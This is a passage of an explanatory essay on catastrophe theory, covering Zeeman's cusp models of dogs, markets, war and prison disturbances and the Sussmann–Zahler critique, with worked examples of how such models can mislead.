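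Thom denied that mutations are strictly random. He argued that of two possible mutations, the one with the better effect on metabolism must be more probable, because metabolism acts back on the DNA. Biologists had already tested a related idea, that bacteria become resistant to a virus because they need to. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them all to a virus. The number of resistant bacteria varied enormously from culture to culture, as one would expect if resistance had arisen by chance at various times before the virus arrived. This counts against the idea that need produces resistance, though Thom's claim was about metabolism. One could test his claim too, by counting helpful and harmful mutations before selection has had time to act. But Thom called the effect "probably very weak" and set no lower limit on it, so he could have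 dismissed any negative result.

An observation could disprove the predation loop without precise measurement. The route around the tip has no jump, so the sated predator must become hungry gradually. The loop would be wrong if a researcher could recognize the prey state in an animal's brain and found that it switched on all at once, hours after a meal and with nothing in sight. But Thom did not specify what that state would look like in a brain, and he saw little hope of locating even a memory in particular neurons. No brain recording can be evidence against the loop until someone specifies what the prey state looks like.

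## How did Zeeman turn the cusp into models of behavior?

Zeeman built his models from things an observer might be able to see, such as a dog's ears, a price index or a government's policy. Like Thom, he didn't know the equations behind them. The textbook chapter *Applications in the social sciences* explains that a modeler in that position starts from observed features, such as sudden jumps, and looks for a catastrophe that has them.

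In *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman listed five features of the cusp: bimodality, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle and divergence. He advised anyone who found one of these in a process to look for the other four, and he considered a process with more than one a candidate for a cusp model. This is a low bar because, as Rosser notes, the simpler fold can account for every feature except divergence.

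### The enraged and frightened dog

The controls in Zeeman's dog model are rage and fear, which he read from the dog's mouth and ears, as Lorenz had suggested. The state is the dog's behavior, on a scale that runs from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. For each combination of rage and fear, Zeeman imagined a graph of how likely each behavior is. With rage alone, the graph peaks at attack; with fear alone, at retreat; and with neither, at neutral behavior. When both are high, the graph has a peak at each end and a valley at neutral. A model in which rage and fear canceled out would wrongly predict an indifferent dog. Zeeman supposed that the dog's behavior stays at a peak, so the graph turned upside down serves as the potential.

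Zeeman's model uses bared teeth to measure rage, a control variable, but treats snarling as a state. Because a snarling dog bares its teeth, the same observation counts as both. A proper test would need another measure of rage, such as how recently someone took away the dog's bone.

Rage and fear each favor one outcome, so Zeeman called them conflicting factors. Combining them gives the normal and splitting factors. The difference between rage and fear pushes the dog toward attack or flight, and their sum determines whether both are possible. Zeeman gave no numbers, but suppose that rage and fear run from 0 to 10, and put

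a = 3 − (rage + fear) and b = 2(fear − rage)

into the cusp potential u⁴/4 + au²/2 + bu, with positive u for aggression. Hold rage at 3 and raise fear from zero. The dog keeps attacking well after its fear exceeds its rage, and flees when fear reaches about 5.45. If its fear then subsides, it doesn't attack again until fear is down to about 2.32. Zeeman called the first jump a flight catastrophe. There is also an attack catastrophe, in which a frightened dog becomes steadily angrier and suddenly attacks. At rage 3 and fear 4, a dog that was angry first is attacking and a dog that was afraid first is fleeing.

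If rage starts at 4, the dog never flees under these formulas, even when fear reaches 10, because the two-state region widens faster than rising fear moves the dog across it. If the 2 in the formula for b were a 3, the dog would flee at a fear of about 6.8. Zeeman wrote that an enraged dog made progressively more fearful "will eventually break off its attack and retreat", but whether it does depends on how rage and fear are scaled. Only observations of dogs, not Thom's theorem, could show whether he was right, and Zeeman reported none.

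His model of territorial fish would have been easier to test. Some tropical fish keep permanent nests on coral reefs, and Zeeman took the controls to be the size of an invading fish and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger one far from home flees until it is close to its nest, then turns and fights. A fish that starts at the nest chases the invader away and gives up at some distance. Zeeman deduced that the fish is farther from its nest when it gives up a chase than when it stops fleeing and fights. Measuring both distances in a large enough tank could prove him wrong. A result in his favor would be evidence of hysteresis, though not specifically of a cusp.

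### What follows from bimodality

Bimodality alone doesn't imply a cusp, but Zeeman also assumed that the dog has only one likely behavior when it feels only rage, only fear or neither. That assumption lets one prove much more, provided that the dog's behavior follows a smooth, generic potential with one state variable.

A triangle in the control plane with one side along the rage axis, one along the fear axis, and a third joining high rage to high fear must contain at least one cusp point. On the two axes the potential has a single equilibrium. Partway along the third side it has two dips, the attack and flight states, with a ridge between them, so the attack state merges with the ridge at one place on that side and the flight state merges with it at another. Inside the triangle, such merging points form lines. A line can't stop inside the triangle or leave through the axes, where nothing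 merges, so the line that starts where the attack state merges must end where the flight state does. But the attack state lies above the ridge on the behavior scale and the flight state lies below it, and the line can change from one kind of merger to the other only at a cusp point.

Zeeman's conclusion was therefore better than the reason he gave for it. The conclusion depends on how the dog behaves under one emotion at a time, which he described as easy to predict but did not measure. Even if he was right about that behavior, the triangle could contain three cusp points instead of one. The argument also doesn't determine the width of the two-state region, and whether the dog with rage at 4 ever runs away depends on that width.

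### Arguments and self-pity

For a human argument, Zeeman kept anger and fear as the controls and replaced the dog's behavior with the intensity of the conflict. Calm people can discuss a question rationally. As anger and fear rise together, people lose the middle ground and must either assert or concede, then insult or apologize, and finally choose between fury and tears. Zeeman therefore advised anyone whose case is likely to provoke both anger and fear to state it and leave, so that the other person can calm down enough to think about it.

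In the self-pity model the controls are frustration and anxiety, and the state is a mood, which Zeeman thought people could identify directly in themselves. High anxiety traps a child in self-pity. Sympathy often fails to help, but a sarcastic remark adds frustration until the mood jumps to anger, and from there the child can calm down. Zeeman thought the model made clear why sarcasm can work where sympathy fails, but to get this result he had to assume that sympathy leaves the child's anxiety unchanged. If sympathy reduced anxiety while frustration was low, the same cusp would let the self-pity fade smoothly.

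### Markets, wars and revolutions

According to Rosser, Zeeman's 1974 stock-market model was the earliest published application of catastrophe theory in economics. *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?* (Barunik and Vosvrda, 2009) summarizes its hypotheses before fitting a later version to market data. Zeeman distinguished fundamentalists, who estimate what a company is worth, from chartists, who look at past prices and follow the trend. The state variable is the rate at which the share index rises or falls. Excess demand for stock is the normal factor, and the share of the market in speculators' hands is the splitting factor. The index responds smoothly to demand when speculators hold little of the market, but when they hold a lot, a rising market can keep rising while demand weakens, until a small further drop in demand brings a crash.

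The standard cusp is symmetric between upward and downward jumps, so Zeeman needed another reason why markets crash more often than they jump upward. He proposed a feedback loop. A falling market drives out speculators, which lowers the splitting factor. Shares become cheap, long-term investors return, and the index recovers smoothly because few speculators are left. The recovery then attracts speculators again. The market circles the tip of the cusp, jumping once per lap, much like Thom's hungry predator. If speculators stayed in throughout the slump, the same cusp could produce an upward jump when demand returned, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the feedback. Robbin notes that Zeeman sometimes wrote this feedback as differential equations. He also points out that the market adjusts, a problem that doesn't arise with dogs.

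Zeeman developed his war model with the mathematician C. A. Isnard. Political scientists had reason to be interested. Holt, Job and Markus (1978) complained in *Catastrophe Theory and the Study of War* that existing methods couldn't satisfactorily explain why some wars start suddenly and others build up gradually, when the supposed causes vary smoothly in both cases. A cusp allows for both, since a path produces a sudden jump if it crosses the two-state region and a gradual change if it goes around the tip.

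In Zeeman's model of war, the controls are the threat to a nation and the cost of war, and the state is the nation's policy, which ranges from surrender to negotiation to full-scale attack. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves. The government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support, so the policy stays at a peak of public support. A threatened nation may make concession after concession and then suddenly declare war, or escalate a costly war and then suddenly surrender.

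This is the only one of these models in which the system climbs its peak for an obvious reason, which is that governments want support. But Zeeman's government moves only in small steps, each more popular than the last. It therefore follows the rule of perfect delay, and once at war it fights on until attack is no longer even a local peak of opinion. A government that compared all the available policies and chose the most popular would follow the Maxwell convention and change course sooner, even with the same public. Zeeman saw hysteresis in the delays before nations declare war or surrender. But a far-sighted government might also delay if reversing its policy had drawbacks of its own, so we can't tell from a delay alone whether a government is looking ahead or only moving in small steps.

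Where compromise is possible, the cusp is the wrong form, so Zeeman used the butterfly, which can have a third stable state between the other two. He applied it to war policy and, with the psychotherapist J. Hevesi, to anorexia. In their model, patients who alternate between fasting and gorging are jumping between two states, and reassurance during a trance creates a third, from which they can return to normal eating. Zeeman reported that in a survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, only Hevesi's said they had been completely cured. Even if the treatment worked, its success is weak evidence for the butterfly model, since reassurance might help for many other reasons.

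Zwick (1978), in *Dialectics and Catastrophe*, applied the cusp to Marx's theory of history, in which conflict between opposing classes builds gradually and ends in a sudden change of system. The control variables are the strengths of the bourgeoisie and the working class, and the state variable is roughly how far production is socialized. At the fourth of the seven stages Zwick traced, workers realize that their interests conflict with the owners', and socialism appears as a second stable state. Capitalism persists after the balance of power has shifted, and then collapses.

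Zwick acknowledged that the mathematics contributed little. He wrote that catastrophe theory does not supply the path, that his reading added no new content to Marx, and that it would suit rival theories of conflict equally well. In a 2009 note, he said he would no longer write the same paper, though he still found much of it useful.

The table separates what Zeeman and Zwick took from observation from what they added.

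| Model | Observed | Assumed | Deduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Angry, frightened dogs attack or flee and are seldom neutral | The face shows rage and fear; either emotion alone gives one behavior; the dog stays at a peak of likelihood | Sudden attack or flight, depending on which emotion came first |
| Stock market | Bull and bear markets; sudden crashes and slow recoveries | Speculators split the market; the index reacts faster than the controls; slumps drive speculators out | Worse crashes when speculators hold more; smooth recoveries |
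| War | Opinion divides into hawks and doves; nations delay before war or surrender | Threat and cost shape opinion; the government seeks support in small steps | Sudden war or surrender; opposite policies in two similar nations |
| Revolution | Nothing beyond Marx's account | Class strengths are conflicting factors; history follows a chosen path | The old system outlasts the shift in power, then collapses |

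Slow recoveries appear in two columns of the stock-market row. Zeeman added the feedback to explain them, so they can't also count as a successful prediction.

### Attractors in the brain

Zeeman's model assumed that a dog does whatever is most likely, but he admitted that he had nothing comparable to the energy in his rubber-band machine to explain why. He called his account "a phenomenological model only" and wrote that it could not yet be said to explain what the dog does. It needed what he called a dynamic, something that holds the dog on one peak of likelihood and moves it to another when the first disappears.

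Zeeman looked for the dynamic in the brain, which he also discussed in a short conference paper, *Brain modelling* (1976). The brain's neurons form interconnected networks, which can have attractors. Nobody knew the mechanism behind a mood like self-pity, but Zeeman argued that the mood's existence as a stable state "implies that that mechanism is an attractor". He thought the most likely place for it was the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, because its networks are so densely connected that they may act as a unit.

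If this step is sound, anyone who sees an animal persist in some behavior can infer an attractor in its brain, without asking what the animal wants. But persistence doesn't establish an attractor, because the system must also return to the same state after a small disturbance. A marble on a level table stays where you put it, but if you nudge it, it stays in the new place, so it has no attractor. A bad mood may last all afternoon because its cause is still present, or because it fades slowly. To find out whether the mood is an attractor, one would have to interrupt it briefly, keep the controls the same and see whether it came back. Zeeman wrote that a disturbed mood does come back quickly, but he derived this from the model.

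The peaks of likelihood are no better as evidence. Suppose someone photographs a clock's pendulum at random moments. About 29 percent of the pictures will show it in the last twentieth of its path at either end, and only about 6 percent in the middle tenth, because it moves slowest at the ends. A graph of how often it appears at each position has two peaks with a valley between them, like the graph for the angry, frightened dog. Yet the pendulum's attractor is the whole swing, not a resting state at either end.

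Zeeman knew that brains have cyclic attractors, and gave the alpha rhythm, a regular electrical oscillation, as an example. He wrote that mathematicians did not yet know the rules for jumps between such attractors, and that no complete theory of brain dynamics existed. Thom's theorem covers only systems that settle at a point, so Zeeman needed a reason to think moods do. Dense connections are not enough, since the heart's pacemaker cells are also closely connected, and they beat together instead of settling at a point. Yet later in the article he wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, the process "must be described by a catastrophe".

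A brain may also produce reliable behavior without settling into a stable state. Rabinovich and Muezzinoglu (2010), in *Nonlinear dynamics of the brain*, discuss transients as an alternative to attractors. A network can linger near one pattern of activity and then move to the next, in an order that stays the same despite small changes to the network. Each pause might look like a stable mood to an observer.

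Zeeman also reduced billions of neurons to a single axis. He was right that the theorem allows this near a cusp, but it guarantees only that some suitable variable exists. That variable might be a mixture of many kinds of brain activity and need not correspond to a scale from retreat to attack. Zeeman expected experiments to decide the matter. He looked forward to seeing such models tested in the coming decade, and wrote that "only then can we judge the true worth of the method".

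## What did the prison model measure, and how well did it fit?

Hall, Harrison and colleagues (1976), a group of five that included Zeeman, modeled disturbances during 1972 at Gartree, a high-security prison in the English Midlands. They used figures the prison already kept, such as punishments and sickness, so their model came closer to a real test than the dog or the war model did. But the figures were doubtful measures of what they stood for, and fitting a surface to points the modeler has already seen proves very little.

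Two of the five people who built the model, Peter Shapland and Hugh Marriage, were psychologists in the prison service. The Prison Department's psychology directorate issued the model as a 20-page report, *A model for prison disturbances* (1975). A five-page version, *Prison disturbances* (1976), appeared in the proceedings of a Seattle conference, and the main paper appeared in the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology*.

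### From pressure gauges to a cusp

Shapland had already set out part of the idea in a 1973 *Prison Service Journal* article that compared a prison to a bomb. The walls keep the pressure in, and the pressure depends on the kinds of prisoners and how the staff control them. Because a prison ultimately rests on force, Shapland expected prisoners to become more alienated the more coercion the staff used. He wanted "pressure gauges" to show when trouble was building, and suggested making them from existing records of disciplinary reports, petitions and applications, sickness and sabotage. He admitted there was no research on whether such gauges would work.

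Marriage had meanwhile studied disturbances in adult men's prisons in the second half of 1972, using eleven variables from the central prison index. Long average sentences combined with low age best predicted the extent of a prison's disturbances. Shapland called this tentative and wanted the study repeated. Even if the finding holds up, age and sentence length change too slowly within one prison to explain why trouble starts in a particular week.

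The Gartree model used quantities that can change faster. According to Rosser, the authors measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as sickness plus governor's applications (requests to see the governor) plus welfare visits. Tension was the normal factor and alienation the splitting factor, so sudden outbreaks and delayed recoveries should occur only when alienation is high. Rosser says the authors interpreted a scatter of data points as showing two cusp surfaces, presumably one for calm and one for disorder.

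### What the records counted

Critics called the prison model's variables arbitrary and spurious, and its statistical methods improper. Rosser, who defends many other uses of catastrophe theory, concedes that most of the criticism of this model seems valid.

The alienation score is the easiest to fault because it is based on punishment and segregation, which staff impose on prisoners. These measure coercion, and they measure alienation only if Shapland was right that coercion alienates people.

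Disorder also raises the alienation score that is supposed to explain it, because staff punish and segregate inmates who riot. Patrick, Dorman and Marsh (1999), in *Simulating Correctional Disturbances*, built this response into a computer model of a prison, in which worse behavior brings harsher coercion. The bared teeth in Zeeman's dog model raised a similar problem.

Staff can also choose what to record. *Predicting major prison incidents*, a report funded by Australia's Criminology Research Council, notes that officers may report fewer incidents as unrest grows and their own morale falls, because they want to avoid conflict. A score based on punishments could then fall as the danger rose. Recording habits can also change for reasons unrelated to unrest. After prisons in Victoria introduced a computerized reporting system, officers reported 1,711 incidents in 1988 (about 143 a month) and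 2,179 in the first nine months of 1989 (about 242 a month). The report attributes the rise mainly to officers getting used to the system.

The tension score adds together three different things. Sickness goes up when prisoners are miserable, but also when there is flu. A prisoner who applies to see the governor may be frustrated, but presumably still expects an answer, and a prison where people have stopped applying might be in a worse state. The researcher David Aziz found something similar when he compared two maximum-security prisons in New York State, Green Haven and Attica. A count of grievances would not have distinguished them, because prisoners filed about the same number at each. But Green Haven, which Aziz had picked as the most crisis-prone prison in the state, took twice as long to deal with them.

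The authors could have put each of the five kinds of record into the alienation score, the tension score or neither, which allows 180 pairs of scores even if every record counts equally. The pair they used makes some intuitive sense, but so do several others.

Disorder is also difficult to score. Shapland distinguished riots, which are unplanned and start from a single event such as a fight, from demonstrations, which prisoners plan. Scoring both on one scale makes a planned sit-down look like a sudden jump over the edge of a cusp, even though its organizers may have chosen the day. Shapland also listed outside influences on disturbances, including events at other prisons and the prisoners' organization PROP. The number of sick prisoners at Gartree gives no information about a protest at another prison that Gartree's prisoners have decided to copy.

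### Two levels from scrambled numbers

A surface drawn after the fact would be weak evidence even with perfect measurements. The table lists invented scores for eight weeks, in order of tension. The disorder scores are the numbers 1 to 8 in scrambled order.

| Tension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The best straight line through these points is flat, at a disorder of 4.5, and misses the actual scores by 2 on average. Someone who expects a cusp can instead draw two levels, at 2.5 and 6.5, and assign each week to the nearer one, which reduces the average miss to 1. The two levels would fit just as well if we scrambled the scores again, because tension played no part in choosing them. The picture still looks persuasive because there are calm weeks at tensions of 1, 3, 6 and 8 and disorderly weeks at 2, 4,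 5 and 7, as if both states were possible over most of the range.

Now suppose the investigator has to predict the ninth week's disorder score, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The investigator must pick one of the two levels before seeing the score. Either level will miss by 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the flat line, even though using two levels halved the error for the earlier weeks.

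A cusp requires two levels of disorder and also limits where the prison can jump between them. With alienation held fixed, the prison should jump into disorder only at high tension and back to calm only at low tension. But Thom's theorem doesn't fix where "high" and "low" begin, so a modeler can choose those values after plotting the data.

Sussmann and Zahler drew a much broader conclusion. Their main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) was the war model, but according to Rosser they also argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a good fit in one region can never confirm the shape of the whole. Rosser answers that this would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model. He is right, because a cusp used to predict new weeks can fail, as the two levels did. But this defends cusp models in general and does little to support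 the Gartree study. Loren Cobb's statistical methods for fitting a cusp began to appear only in 1978.

### What a proper test would need

To test the model properly, the investigators would have to decide in advance which records to use, how to weight them and how to score disorder. Ideally, whoever scored disorder wouldn't see the other figures.

They would also have to decide in advance how to smooth the data, because smoothing can produce hysteresis by itself. Suppose disorder equals tension every week, and both rise by one point a week from 0 to 10 and then fall at the same rate. Disorder depends only on current tension, so there is no hysteresis. Suppose we then replace each week's disorder with the average of that week and the four before it. When tension is 6, the averaged disorder is 4 on the way up and 8 on the way down, so the averaging alone produces a loop like the cusp's.

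The cusp model would also need to be compared with alternatives. The simplest is a smooth model in which disorder rises with tension, and rises more steeply when alienation is high. A stronger alternative would also carry part of one week's disorder over to the next. If 70 percent carried over and two periods had the same steady tension and alienation, but one started 10 points more disorderly, the gap would be 7 points after one week and less than 1 point after seven. Under the cusp model, the gap could last indefinitely if tension and alienation stayed inside the two-state region and nothing large disturbed the prison. A few weeks of steady conditions could therefore distinguish the two models, though such conditions might not occur when an investigator needs them.

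Patrick and colleagues offer an alternative simulation, which has almost fifty variables and does not assume a cusp. In it, the prison's methods of control usually keep prisoners compliant, but the same methods occasionally produce periods of bad behavior. Recurring trouble in a prison is therefore not enough to favor a cusp model.

Finally, the investigators would need a lot of fresh data. Serious disturbances are rare, so one year at one prison contains few jumps to test. Minor incidents are more common but still too rare. *Predicting major prison incidents* found that even a prison of about 500 people could expect only about ten assaults and cases of property damage a month. If such incidents happen independently, chance alone will produce a month with 15 or more about once a year. An investigator who saw 15 in the month before a riot might easily mistake them for a warning.

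Aziz's warning system illustrates the need for fresh data. He tried 79 indicators at Green Haven and Attica, then selected five for long-term monitoring. The indicators could distinguish between the two prisons' past riot records, but the Australian report found no evidence that they predicted later riots. With 79 indicators and only two prisons, some were bound to differ in the expected direction by chance.

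### After the study

Gartree itself could have supplied some of the fresh data. In the *Prison Service Journal* in October 1981, Philip Wheatley, a former assistant governor, listed riots there in 1974 and 1978 among the most important since 1969. Someone could have left the model as it stood for 1972 and applied it to the records from the months before each riot. There is no sign that anyone did this or tested the model on another prison.

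The prison service doesn't seem to have used the model either, although its own psychologists had helped to write the paper. Wheatley complained that there had been little open analysis of how and why the riots happened. According to the Australian report, an official inquiry into the widespread disturbances in English prisons in 1986 did not consider whether early warning was possible or desirable. In 1999, Patrick and colleagues listed six families of traditional theories of prison riots, and the cusp was not among them.

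Governors had practical reasons to be wary of any such gauge. If a prison had one riot every five years, and a gauge always detected it but also gave a false alarm in 5 percent of the other weeks, the governor would get about 13 false alarms for every riot. The Australian report warns that a governor who reacts to all of them may look jumpy and add to the tension, while one who ignores them may get the blame when a riot comes. It also notes that prisoners often warn staff of a major disturbance hours or days ahead. The cusp model would therefore be worth using only if it predicted riots better than officers who listen to prisoners.

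The report did test one kind of early warning on the Victorian data, changes in the rate of selected minor incidents. These changes would not have predicted either of the two major incidents there in 1988 and 1989. In a cusp, disorder changes only a little until the jump, so this result isn't evidence against one. The warning would have to come from rising tension and alienation, and there is no evidence that the Gartree scores ever gave such a warning.

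## What did the critics object to, and which objections held?

The Gartree model was one of many that Sussmann and Zahler attacked. They thought most of these models relied on the prestige of Thom's theorem without using it, and explained nothing. Much of this criticism was right, particularly about Zeeman's models of society. But one of their objections depended on a then-fashionable economic doctrine, and another would have ruled out much of ordinary statistics.

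### From preprint to headline

Sussmann's 1975 paper in *Synthese* drew mostly on mathematical sources. *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), his paper for the Philosophy of Science Association, covered only applications in political science, sociology and economics. Sussmann admitted to a "Popperian" bias, a reference to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He therefore left out Thom's applied work, apart from one example. This was reasonable, since Thom did not offer testable predictions, but it meant that most of the criticism fell on Zeeman.

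In February 1977 Sussmann and Zahler began circulating a much longer critique as a preprint. Kolata's article in *Science* followed in April, before any of their joint work had appeared in a journal, so many scientists read the critique's conclusions long before they could easily read its arguments. Sussmann and Zahler published a summary in *Nature* that October, and the full version, *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978), filled a hundred pages of *Synthese*.

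The critics' objections were narrower than the headline of Kolata's article, "The Emperor Has No Clothes", suggested. Sussmann and Zahler did not dispute Thom's theorem. According to Rosser, they also agreed that catastrophe theory could be useful in physics and engineering, where the equations come from known laws.

Zeeman, Stewart, Guckenheimer and others answered in *Nature* that December. One of the letters, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977), was by Berry, a physicist who had applied the theory to caustics, where the quantity to be minimized is known from optics. The critics' main objections hardly applied to work like that. Zahler responded to the letters with a one-page note, *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978).

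Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, complained that the *Nature* article contained many errors and misquotations, and that Zahler's reply added new ones. His most specific example was John Kozak and Craig Benham's model of denaturation, in which a protein loses its folded shape. Poston said that the critics didn't know of the second and third papers in the series, and that these had already dealt with every objection that didn't depend on misrepresentation. Poston was hardly neutral, since he and Stewart had just written a textbook on the theory. But both papers had appeared before the *Nature* article, so the critics could have found them.

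### What the theorem adds

Sussmann and Zahler argued against the social models in a paper on Isnard and Zeeman's model of war. They wrote that such models used no deep mathematics and that Thom's theorem was "inherently uninformative for applications".

The critics were right about the war model as Isnard and Zeeman presented it. If public support has two peaks and the government stays on one of them, policy has to jump when that peak disappears. Showing this requires only finding where a cubic equation has a repeated root, not Thom's theorem. The theorem adds only that another generic formula with two controls would look similar near the tip of the cusp. It gives no reason to think that public support has this shape, or that the policies in question are close enough to the tip for the theorem to apply.

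Stewart replied at length in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. He distinguished physicists, who deduce a catastrophe from an established theory, from social scientists, who usually have no such theory and propose a catastrophe based on observations. He argued that Thom's theorem still helps social scientists because it identifies the simplest forms that don't depend on a special coincidence, and these are sensible to try first, though he acknowledged that "none of this proves anything nor is it meant to."

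That is sensible advice about where to start, but anyone who gives it concedes the critics' point. If the cusp is only a good first guess, the war model has the same standing as any other guess, and the difficulty of Thom's proof doesn't make it more credible.

Stewart's reply about the number of variables was better. Critics had complained that aggression in dogs is too complicated to plot on a single axis. He answered that the single axis is a conclusion of the theorem. Even if describing an aggressive dog took a thousand variables, a single combination of them would be enough to describe the jump near a cusp, "provided only two control variables are effectively operating". He thought almost any random combination would do. If so, the dog model can be tested, because the dog's heart rate and posture should jump at the same moment as its behavior.

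The condition about two controls is hard to meet because a dog's behavior also depends on hunger, training and whether its owner is nearby. Stewart accepted that holding these other influences constant was the real problem. A physicist can purify copper and draw it into a uniform wire, he wrote, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog". Uncontrolled influences can hide hysteresis. In the cusp potential with a = −3, the state jumps down at b = 2 and back up at b = −2. Suppose an unnoticed factor adds an amount between −3 and 3 to b, fixed within each trial but different from trial to trial. The experimenter will record downward jumps anywhere from −1 to 5 and upward jumps anywhere from −5 to 1. Because these ranges overlap, a plot of all the trials together may not show the hysteresis clearly, even though every trial has it.

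The critics also overlooked that one can deduce a catastrophe without knowing the equations. Poston cited a 1953 paper in which the physicist Léon Van Hove showed that the distribution of a crystal's vibration frequencies must have singularities, whatever the forces between the atoms, because the crystal's structure repeats. A running track illustrates the idea. If the temperature varies smoothly around the track, there must be a warmest point and a coolest point, whatever the weather, and at both of them the temperature momentarily stops changing as one runs past.

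The argument about the triangle of rage and fear in Zeeman's dog model is similar and can be adapted to war. Suppose that opinion always favors a single policy when only threat is high or only cost is high, but splits in two when both are high. If support varies smoothly and generically with a single policy variable, there must be a cusp point somewhere in between. This argument does use the classification of singularities, so Isnard and Zeeman could have got something out of the mathematics, though they would still have needed evidence that opinion behaves this way at the edges.

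### Potentials and time

Thom's theorem requires a potential, and the critics objected that hardly any of the behavioral models had one. Rosser considers this a serious problem for many economic applications too. The economist Yves Balasko, who had used catastrophe theory to study how prices balance supply and demand across a whole economy, came to agree with the critics. Rosser lists a few economic models that do have a potential, including Tönu Puu's models of regional trade.

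One proposed way out is to accept a weaker kind of function. The economist Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested in 1989 that a Lyapunov function might be enough. This is a quantity that decreases as the system moves, although the system need not follow the direction of steepest descent. For example, take a system with two state variables that obey

dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y.

The system spirals in toward zero, and x² + y² decreases all the way, which makes it a Lyapunov function. But the system doesn't follow the gradient of any potential. If it did, y would affect the rate of change of x exactly as x affects the rate of change of y, and here the two effects have opposite signs. So a system can settle reliably without having a potential of the kind Thom assumed. Rosser points out that this doesn't solve the problem for a purely qualitative model, because without equations nobody can generally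 show that a Lyapunov function exists either.

Zeeman needed to show only that a dog's attack state breaks down in a particular way, not that its whole brain minimizes something. The state must lose its stability in only one direction, without starting to oscillate, while every other disturbance dies away quickly. Near the point where this happens, one variable governs what the system does next, and a system with one variable always has a potential. Zeeman had no evidence that the attack state breaks down this way, so the objection stands, but answering it would require much less than the critics implied.

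A related objection, which Guckenheimer raised in 1973, is that the theory doesn't allow time to be used as a control parameter. Thom had used it that way in his account of the embryo, and many later modelers did the same. Equivalence, as Robbin defines it, allows any smooth, reversible change of the controls, including changes that mix time with position. Suppose a boundary between tissues forms at position 1 at hour 0 and at position 0 at hour 1. If we replace the time t with t + 2x, where x is the position, the first event moves to time 2 and the second stays at time 1. Their order has reversed, yet the theorem treats the two descriptions as equivalent. The order in which tissues form is often what an embryologist wants to explain.

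Thom replied in 1983 that one can embed the catastrophe in a larger system that includes time, as long as the larger system cuts across the catastrophe set rather than running along it. Rosser accepts the reply in principle but thinks the condition would be very hard to check. A safer answer to Guckenheimer's point is to leave time out of the control variables.

The critics also complained that Thom's list leaves out most of the ways a system can change abruptly. Stewart blamed popular articles for the mistaken idea that the list covers them all. But Zeeman had made that claim in his own magazine article, and the critics were right to object to it. As Rosser says, the complaint doesn't apply to someone who claims only that some abrupt changes are folds or cusps.

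### Vague variables and doubtful numbers

Sussmann and Zahler called the hypotheses of the war model "ambiguous or far-fetched". Its two controls, threat and cost, show the ambiguity. Cost might mean the losses people expect or the losses they have already suffered. Expected losses can deter a government from starting a war, but past losses can build up only once it is fighting. A larger enemy army also raises both threat and cost, so it isn't clear how far one can change without the other. Two historians could plot the same war as quite different paths, and they couldn't use the model to settle who is right.

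Stewart answered that these are the ordinary difficulties of social science, and that catastrophe models make them neither easier nor harder. The first claim is fair, but catastrophe models probably make the difficulties somewhat harder. Since the theorem permits any smooth change of controls, a modeler whose data don't fit can redefine threat or cost and keep the cusp. A straight-line model is harder to keep this way, because rescaling one variable nonlinearly usually turns the line into a curve.

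F. Craig Johnson and R. C. Lacher, who organized the naval report, took the criticism seriously but wanted the work to continue. They recommended funding a project only if the researchers named the variables in advance, argued in their proposal that the model was plausible, and explained which variables they could measure and how. The war model would have failed the measurement requirement. Johnson and Lacher also warned against proposals that confused the model with reality or promised to solve major problems with little effort. Zeeman and Stewart were among those who reviewed a draft of the report.

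When modelers supplied numbers, the critics called them spurious. Their main target was the Gartree study, and they were mostly right about it. Rosser notes that this charge, combined with the complaint about vagueness, let critics dismiss a model as useless if it had no numbers and as improper if it did. Together the two objections would rule out every model only if no one could ever fit a cusp properly, but Cobb published his first method for doing so in the same volume of *Behavioral Science* as the critics' paper on war. Rosser finds it striking that few of the critics seem to have known of Cobb's work.

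*Behavioral Science* also published the most vigorous defenses. Terence Oliva and Christel Capdevielle argued there in 1980 that Sussmann and Zahler had thrown the baby out with the bathwater, and Stephen Guastello, who went on to fit cusps to psychological data, defended the theory in 1981. The bathwater metaphor implies that some of the models deserved to be rejected. Rosser uses it to make the same concession, calling what the critics found "pretty dirty bathwater".

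### Restating the jump

The most damaging criticism in the paper on war is Sussmann and Zahler's claim that the catastrophes are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". Historians already know that nations sometimes go to war suddenly, and drawing a folded surface with a jump in it doesn't explain why.

Stewart thought this argument would condemn any attempt to fit a formula to data. Kepler's ellipses restated the observed positions of the planets, and Ohm's law, which makes the current in a wire proportional to the voltage, restated a set of points on a straight line. But Ohm's law holds for every ordinary wire, and it gave physicists the concept of resistance, which they could then study in its own right. Similarly, researchers have to notice a hysteresis loop before they can ask how its size varies between species of fish.

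The comparison with Ohm's law weakens the case for the war model. If 1 volt drives 2 amperes through a wire, Ohm's law predicts 6 amperes at 3 volts, and one meter reading can prove that prediction wrong. Someone who fits a cusp by eye to the outbreak of one war has no scale for threat or cost, so they can't predict the level of threat at which the next war will start. Stewart himself wrote that a theory which explains only the data it was built on "is not especially useful".

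Even so, "only a restatement" is too strong as a general charge. A cusp implies hysteresis and a smooth route around the tip, as well as jumps. If the modeler has seen only the jumps, the other two are new claims that may prove false. Zeeman's prediction of hysteresis in territorial fish is the clearest case. Historians already knew about the delays before war and surrender, so hysteresis was not a new claim there.

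The critics also said that some predictions were false. An empty model can't make a false prediction, but the two charges are compatible if they concern different models. By Popper's standard, a refuted model is better than one that nobody could refute. Zeeman's model of the nerve impulse had explicit equations, so researchers could compare it with recordings from real nerves, and they were still arguing about it in 1981. The war model offered nothing comparable to test.

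### Predictions that depend on the coordinates

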